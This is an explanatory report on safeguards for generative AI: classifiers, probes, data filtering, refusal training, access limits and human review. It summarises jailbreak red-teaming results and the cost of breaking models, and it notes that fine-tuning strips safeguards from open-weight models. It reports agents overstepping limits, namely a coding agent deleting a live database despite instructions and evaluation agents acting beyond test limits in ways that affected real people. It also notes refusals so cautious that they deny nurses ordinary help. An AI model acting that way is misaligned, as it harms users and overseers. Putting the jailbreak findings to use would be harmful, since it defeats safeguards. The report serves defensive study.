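# Human oversight and safeguards for generative AI: how technical, legal and organisational measures combine

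## What can be done to make a generative AI system safer, and who can do it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. ChatGPT is a familiar example, but companies also build generative AI into medical records, banking software and programming tools, and some versions can carry out tasks on a computer. Such software can give a dangerous answer, help someone who intends harm, or do something nobody asked for. A measure is any step that lowers the risk of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a measure can make harm less likely or less severe.

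Many people can help make a generative AI system safer, from the engineers who train the model to the patient who reads a message drafted with it. Their options depend on their role.

### Models, systems and the people around them

A generative AI system is built around a model, which is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a company's computers adjust during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers collect and clean the data, then spend weeks or months on pre-training, which gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for the kind of answer people prefer. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so when a model produces a wrong dose, no engineer can look up the faulty line and correct it.

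People usually use a generative AI model as part of a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Safeguards are technical measures that can be applied to the model or to the software around it. Post-training can make the model likely to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, a developer can add a classifier, a separate model that sorts requests, outputs or actions into allowed and blocked. If developers also give a system tools, such as a web browser, and let it plan and carry out a task over many steps, the system is usually called an agent.

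The names for the organisations involved come from the European Union's AI Act, but they can be used anywhere. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. Between them there is often a downstream provider, which builds its own product on a model, frequently one bought from someone else. The user operates the system, and an affected person is anyone its output affects, whether or not they have used it.

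Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients show how these roles are divided. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a website where patients can write to their doctors, and the volume of messages has become a burden. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of one remedy, in which the system drafts a reply and the clinician either edits it or starts from a blank page. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that live trials ran mainly inside the inbox of Epic, a maker of health-records software, often with OpenAI's model GPT-4 and some customisation by the hospital. Here OpenAI is the provider of the model, Epic is the downstream provider, the hospital is the deployer and the patient is the affected person. The clinician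 is both the user and the reviewer, whose job is to check the output and who has the power to reject or correct it. If the hospital's own programmers built the assistant on a bought model and put it into service under the hospital's name, the hospital would also be a provider.

### Misuse, error and unwanted action

A measure that works against one source of harm may do nothing about another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts harms by what drives them. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do damage that its developer did not intend, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power company. In a mistake, the system's output causes harm that neither the model nor the user predicted. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly,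 to include even a bias that training has left in the model, so "unwanted action by the system itself" is a plainer description of this group.

At the hospital, an outsider might misuse the system by hiding instructions in a portal message to get another patient's records in the drafted reply. The system could also make an error, such as giving a wrong dose in answer to an innocent question. An agent told to clear the inbox could take unwanted action by sending its drafts without waiting for approval.

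People who misuse a model adapt and try again, so Shah and colleagues propose training it to refuse, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, and monitoring for people who probe the limits. Errors need different safeguards, because a filter that blocks requests for poison recipes will not catch a wrong dose in the model's answer. Since errors involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering can reduce the risk considerably. It includes testing, releasing in stages, automatically checking actions before they take effect, and keeping the system out of settings where the stakes are extreme. For unwanted action, Shah and colleagues recommend better supervision during training and, in case that fails, treating the model like an employee the company does not trust, with limited access and a log of everything it does.

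The three sources of risk overlap, and Shah and colleagues add a fourth, structural risk, for harms that many parties cause together with no single one at fault. They write about harm on a scale that could damage humanity as a whole, and set mistakes aside because they expect few to reach that scale. A hospital would rank the risks differently, because mistakes are most of what it has to worry about.

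Others object to tracing harm back to the model. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm arises from people, organisations and technology together, and compares the model to the levee that broke in Hurricane Katrina. Rebuilding the flood defences cost $14.5 billion, but weakened public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Supporters of working on the model reply that a fix made there reaches every product built on it. That is an advantage when the knowledge itself is dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. The essay's argument is stronger in the case of the wrong dose, because the right dose depends on the patient and the company that trained the model has not seen the patient's chart.

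### The families of measure

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) tried to list everything that organisations might do. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a project based at MIT, they extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research groups published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories, but 16 measures, including advice to avoid hype, did not fit any category. The table sets out the four categories and adds law as a fifth. Its examples come mostly from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*.

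| Family | Measures counted | Examples | When they mainly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and security | 101 | Training on human feedback; filters on requests and outputs; protection of weights against theft | Training and use |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing; release in stages; identity checks; monitoring; emergency shutdown | Release, use and after an incident |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk committees; power to veto a release; protection for whistleblowers | Throughout, most visibly before release |
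| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Published test results; incident reports; ways for users to appeal | Release and after an incident |
| Law | Outside the count | Legal duties; inspections; fines; lawsuits | Before release and after an incident |

The stages are approximate, since a company that tests before release will usually keep testing afterwards, but the timing of a measure still matters. A measure taken in training affects every later user but has to work without knowing the particular case, while one taken during use can take the details into account but has to succeed each time.

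Only about one in eight of the 831 measures is technical. The largest subcategories are testing and auditing, with 127 measures, and risk management, with 125. Training a model to follow human values and intentions accounts for nine. These figures count proposals in documents, and Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how widely organisations have adopted it. They did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they interact.

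The list also has gaps. It covers what organisations can do, chiefly those that build or run the most capable models, and gives much less attention to buyers, regulators and affected people. Two of the 13 sources were a California bill and a draft EU code of practice, so some of the measures began as legal proposals, but no category covers what a regulator or court does to a company that ignores them. When Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used the same taxonomy to sort press reports of AI incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, they had to add a category for legal and enforcement actions. None of the 23 subcategories is devoted to the most familiar measure, having a person read the output before it is used.

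### Three meanings of human oversight

The phrase "human oversight" appears in company policies and in law, notably Article 14 of the AI Act, and people use it for three quite different arrangements.

One is approval, where a person must agree to each output or action before it takes effect. The portal drafts work this way. Timothy Burdick, a physician on a Dartmouth team that studied them, told Today's Hospitalist, in *Writing patient messages with AI*, that he did not foresee a portal answering patients "without a clinician editing it first". Approval takes time on every item. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the team's analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians. Burdick thinks a physician who has to change three quarters of a draft might do better to write the reply from scratch.

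Under monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. This suits a system that does too much for anyone to approve each step, but the person needs time to react. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents make this harder because a failure can cause damage before anyone intervenes. Shah and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system is trained to check with its user before any important action that cannot be undone, and to take other actions without asking.

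In governance, an institution controls the whole undertaking, deciding whether to buy the system, what to use it for and when to switch it off. MIT's governance and oversight category covers this kind of control. A board committee that can veto a release exercises human oversight, even if its members never read an output. A hospital can have any one of the three arrangements without the other two, so describing its assistant as "under human oversight" leaves unclear which of them it has.

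### Who could stop a wrong dose?

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks an AI assistant how to take methotrexate, and the assistant drafts a reply with instructions to take it daily. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them.

The model's provider could have acted first, by testing the model on questions about medicines and training it to leave doses to the prescriber. That would reduce such errors in every hospital that uses the model, but it would also make the drafts less useful where the dose was correct.

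The records company knows more, because its software holds the prescription. It can give the model the patient's medication list along with the message, and add a separate check that compares any dose in the draft with the dose on file. The quality of such a check depends on its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose and the check flags 15 of them, its miss rate is 25%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 sound drafts, its false alarm rate is 5%, but fewer than a quarter of its 64 flags point to a real error. A physician who sees mostly false alarms every day may stop taking the flags seriously.

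Before switching the assistant on, the hospital can test it on old messages, start with a single clinic, or turn off drafting for any question about medicines. A committee can also decline to buy it. Whoever decides will want evidence, but serious injuries are, one hopes, too rare to count, so the hospital will probably measure a proxy for harm, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that physicians catch. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly attack their own models to see whether they can cause a harmless stand-in for damage. They acknowledge that a real attacker might try much harder than they did.

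Once the assistant is in use, the physician receives the draft and can correct or delete it. This review is important. In one simulation that Hu and colleagues cover, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now an old model, and in two of the live trials clinicians used only 12% and 20% of the drafts they received. Still, the physician may be the last professional to see any draft that is sent.

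After that, the patient may catch an error. One draft printed in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* ends with a notice that software generated part of the message and a named person reviewed it. Patients who read such a notice might compare the reply with the label on their medicine or call the pharmacist. Hospitals can encourage these checks, but it would be unwise to rely on them, especially when a patient is ill and trusts the doctor whose name is at the bottom.

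If the patient takes the drug daily and is harmed, the hospital can switch drafting off and search its sent messages for the same mistake. The records company can repair the check, and the provider can retrain the model. The AI Act defines "serious incidents" to include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Its definition of a recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. Regulators and courts matter most here when the companies would rather do nothing. Layering all these measures so that one can fail safely is called defence in depth, but not every layer is available for every model. Some developers, for example, publish their model's weights for anyone to download and cannot recall those copies.

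## How do technical safeguards work, and how often do they fail?

A provider's safeguards range from selecting training data before a model is built to closing customers' accounts long after its release. In between are refusal training, classifiers, probes and limits on access. (Watermarks serve a different purpose, which is to label AI-made content.) Most published tests of these safeguards concern misuse, especially weapons and hacking, so a hospital can learn little from them about how often a wrong dose would go undetected.

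### Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes documents about something dangerous, such as the biology behind a weapon, before pre-training starts. This works because a model has trouble explaining a subject that is absent from its training data. A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the sorting.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-step filter. A keyword search let through every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then examined the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught.

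Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and gave them multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score well on such tests without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, against 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, which never showed the model the choices side by side, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was not reduced.

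When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model that can search the web may therefore find information its developer filtered out, although the person asking could also search for it. The team also taught models false biology to lower their scores on certain questions, but this often raised those scores.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from training data instead of removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. It also did less damage to the models' knowledge of other subjects than removing whole documents did. But filtering can make a model less useful, because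 dangerous and useful knowledge can overlap. Much of what a poisoner would want to know is in pharmacists' textbooks, and a hospital would need a model that knows medicine.

### Training the model to refuse

Most developers leave much dangerous knowledge in the model and train the model not to share it. In post-training, they train it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. They can also write principles and reward answers that follow them, often using a second model to score the answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason through written rules before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced systems, names this technique in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* as one reason some safeguards have improved. Written principles can help with requests that resemble none of the examples.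 Both methods make refusals more likely but don't guarantee them.

People who want an answer anyway look for a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that gets past the safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one of Anthropic's Claude models with jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. With refusal training alone, the model refused 14% of them. Because the test used only jailbreak attempts, this figure does not measure how the model responds to direct questions.

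One explanation is that refusal training doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that refusal training adds a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Refusal training can also make a model too cautious. The model may refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal, although a nurse who asks this usually wants to avoid giving it.

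### Classifiers on requests and answers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic based their classifiers on a written list, which they called a constitution. It sets out what to allow, such as high-school chemistry and common medicines, and what to block, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Another model wrote examples of both kinds, software translated and rephrased them for variety, and the classifiers learned from the results. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

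One classifier scored the request. A second scored the answer token by token as the model produced it, and could stop the answer mid-sentence. Anthropic reported that the pair cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Automated attacks are a fairly weak test because they adapt little after failing. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack its classifiers, offering up to $15,000. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Someone making a weapon needs a long series of reliable answers, so one lucky reply is much less useful.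 After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

That result is for an early prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than the version with the 0.38-point increase. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic had a single system that was both that strong and that unobtrusive. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, had found one universal jailbreak against its first-generation classifiers.

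Safeguards can also fail because of errors in the software around the classifier. In the prototype test, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer and a programming error was letting through as many as 128 tokens afterwards.

### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is only 0.1%. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a 5% miss rate flags 95 of the harmful requests. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 flags are correct.

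The hospital's dose check had a false alarm rate fifty times as high as the classifier's, yet nearly a quarter of its flags were right because wrong doses were much more common than harmful requests. Two drafts in 100 contained a wrong dose, while only one request in 10,000 is harmful here. If the million requests included ten harmful ones instead of 100, fewer than 1% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

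The provider would do better to check the 1,095 flagged requests again than to refuse them all, which would turn away about 1,000 people with good reasons for asking. Making the classifier less sensitive would turn away fewer of them, but it would let more of the harmful requests through. Suppose a second, slower and more accurate classifier examines the 1,095, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 90 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the remaining flags are right.

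The second stage raises the number of harmful requests that get through from five to about ten. A provider can catch some of these by making the first stage more sensitive. The first stage's false alarms now only use some extra computing, because the system refuses a request only if the second stage agrees.

Human review becomes possible for the same reason. No team could read a million conversations, but a few people could read 140, or even 1,095 if the stakes were high enough. They might not judge them better than the classifier does.

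### Probes inside the model

The first stage has to examine every request, so it needs to use little compute. As a model works through a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful, using the formula p = σ(w · a + b). The probe multiplies each activation in the list a by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies the function σ, which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

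In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much computation probes and separate classifiers need, using Google's open model Gemma 3 as an example. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or some 20,000 times as many.

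Their own probe ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd word would not set it off. They also adjusted the training so that the probe would not flag the harmless opening of a conversation that turned harmful later. They then tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human testers whose attempts were not used in its training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which was close to the result for a dedicated classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the attacks were recorded, the testers could not adapt to the probe.

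In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, and the final score combines both of their scores. During a month-long background trial on real traffic, which ended on January 1, 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of requests, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal.

Unlike the old pair, the second-stage classifier scores the answer together with the request. Testers had found that a classifier can miss some harmful answers when it scores them without the request. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having testers try to get answers to eight weapons questions. They counted an attack as a serious break if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

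| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
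| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The most convincing result is the drop in extra computing. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first-generation classifiers. The evidence that the safeguards are hard to break is weaker than the table suggests, because it rests on very few breaks. At the rate in the top row, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four breaks. If the attempts were independent, one break or none would occur about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards given to testers also differed between rounds.

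The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

In 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the system with the probe. The paid testers had also failed to find one that got the two-stage system without a probe to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools. A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older classifiers lowered a Claude model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues take limited comfort from this, because the drop varied so much between attacks that someone will probably find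 one that does less damage.

### Limits on what an agent may touch

An agent can do harm without producing any forbidden text, for example by deleting the wrong file. The organisation running it can make some of these actions impossible. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes hard enforcement from soft. In hard enforcement, ordinary software outside the model checks each action against fixed rules and gives the same result every time. Soft enforcement depends on a model, which will probably comply with the rules.

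Baracaldo, who works at IBM Research, uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for the softest kind of safeguard, a rule written into the model's instructions. Her example is a programming agent that deleted a live database after it was clearly told not to change anything. If the agent's account had been read-only, it could not have deleted any records, even if it had misunderstood the instruction.

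The same idea applies to the hospital's inbox. If an agent's account has no permission to send messages, the agent cannot send its drafts without approval, however it interprets a request to clear the backlog. This is somewhat less convenient for the hospital. Hard rules also need precise definitions. Software can enforce "open only this patient's record", but it has no fixed test for "do not alarm the patient", and an account with permission to send email can send bad messages as well as good ones. Baracaldo accepts that soft enforcement is the best available option for vague aims like these.

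Deciding how much access to give an agent is difficult even for specialists. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, and gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some of the activity affected real people and organisations. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

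Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate in ordinary office use could be different, because these agents had been given a hacking task. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidered the design of the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It has since resumed most of its testing.

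### Watching accounts and banning users

Classifiers usually assess one conversation at a time, and a blocked attacker can start another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance that at least one succeeds. Real attackers learn from their failures and may need fewer. But a provider that records flags for each account can notice a user who has triggered a dozen, and can warn, restrict or ban them.

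If the provider suspends any account at its third flag, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 14% chance of getting even one answer first, and very little chance of getting the series of answers that a weapon would require. The rule would also suspend some innocent customers. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, customers who send 1,000 harmless requests would get one flag on average, and about 8% of them would reach three. False alarms are likely to cluster on people such as toxicologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Providers therefore have good reason to have a person review an account before closing it, and to count flags over a limited period.

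These calculations assume that a banned user stays away. A banned user may be able to return quickly by opening an account with another email address, so the value of a ban depends on how well the provider checks identity. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report lists detecting and banning malicious users as a safeguard but gives no figure for how well it works. The trials of Anthropic's classifiers do not provide one either, because participants were paid to keep attacking. In ordinary use, a provider might notice a customer seeking weapons advice before they had made 198,000 attempts.

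### How long safeguards hold against experts

Success rates on a fixed set of attacks become less informative once attackers have seen the defence. The UK AI Security Institute therefore measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested.

For two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. A method that was already public worked on the first, but the second required a new one. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily. The work a company had put into its defences mattered most, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

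In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with cyberattacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In February the institute had announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to develop a jailbreak may become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are.

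*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

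Companies have released newer models since the July test, and the prices are for an attacker with little skill who relies on FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The comparison is still useful because an attacker can switch models when one refuses. A company that spends heavily on safeguards does little to stop a patient attacker while an equally capable model costs $58 to break.

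According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government, concerned about a jailbreak for cyberattacks, barred people who were not US citizens from using the model. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, and the model returned to service the next day. Anthropic could suspend, repair and restore the model because it controlled the computers the model ran on.

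### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up control over these safeguards. Classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. That person also decides what an agent may access, and the developer has no user accounts to monitor. Nobody can recall the copies, so a fix for a newly discovered jailbreak reaches only the people who choose to download it.

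Refusal training stays in a model's weights when they are shared, but it is easy to undo. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on chosen examples, is a routine way to adapt it to a new job. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could remove existing safeguards. This can happen even when the person fine-tuning the model intends no harm. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, a stronger safeguard designed to scramble dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working, while the effect of data filtering remained.

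Filtering training data resists attack better because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with other safeguards.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, even though it made the model ten times as resistant. The attacker would also need some skill and a suitable set of documents, which may be harder to get than the money.

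Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers commonly publish the weights. The team removed virus proteins from the training data, which made the models worse on viruses but about as good as before on other proteins. The filtering affected larger models more and cost more to undo in them. But even for the largest, with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80.

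*DETER* (2026) reports an even quicker recovery. The researchers filtered medical text from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model matched one trained on unfiltered data. When they also trained the model to be bad at predicting medical text, an attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, still only a ten-thousandth of the model's pre-training data.

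The gap between 100,000 and 305 million tokens arises partly because the two studies measured different things. The *DETER* experiment tested how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can pick up a field's style and vocabulary quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions about biology. Neither test measures how much fine-tuning a model would need before it could help someone make a weapon, and all these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

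For a published model, filtering turns an almost free attack into one that requires some money, data and expertise. That could deter a casual user but would do little to deter a well-funded group. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable systems are worth having even though weaker protection elsewhere will eventually let the same abilities spread, because the delay gives others time to prepare. For cyberattacks the delay is short. In 2026 the institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

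## Do human reviewers catch what AI systems get wrong?

Technical safeguards let some harmful outputs and actions through, and many organisations rely on human reviewers to stop them. Like classifiers, reviewers have a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting errors and counting how many get past. The results are mostly discouraging. In three 2026 experiments, people supervising AI agents stopped about 14%, 39% and 60% of the planted problems.

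### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can produce errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the hospital's dose check misses a wrong dose and the physician sends the draft because there was no flag. It can also produce errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when the physician believes the draft rather than the patient's chart. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias, and the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

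To show that an AI caused a person's error, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Despite these errors, the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

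Researchers often measure how much advice changes a person's estimate as a weight, w = (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI suggest 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own judgement. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave it a weight of 0.54. The weight alone does not show bias, because moving towards good advice is sensible.

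Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row, and it can occur even if the person doesn't particularly trust the machine. It is a familiar problem with coding agents, which ask permission to run commands, read files or install software, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work more than growing trust.

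Some people stop reviewing AI actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. Since the collection contains only cases that went wrong, it cannot show how often an attentive user prevented harm.

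Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks turned off. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic thinks this contrast suggests that many people approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one.

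### One dangerous command among many routine ones

A 97% approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic therefore had dangerous commands planted among the requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

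The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. The sampling error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points either way.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The drop fits approval fatigue, but people who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the test at random. Fatigue also cannot explain everything, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

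The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and might have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database was at stake. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

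These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for a company's engineers, let alone for physicians reading drafts. They weaken the comparison with the classifier less, because ownership would have to make people more than six times as vigilant to match it on dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm scoring 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

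This evidence comes from real projects, unlike the experiment's, but it is weaker evidence about cause because people chose their own mode, whereas the experiment had the testers and the classifier judge the same commands. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also used a model as the grader, which could make mistakes.

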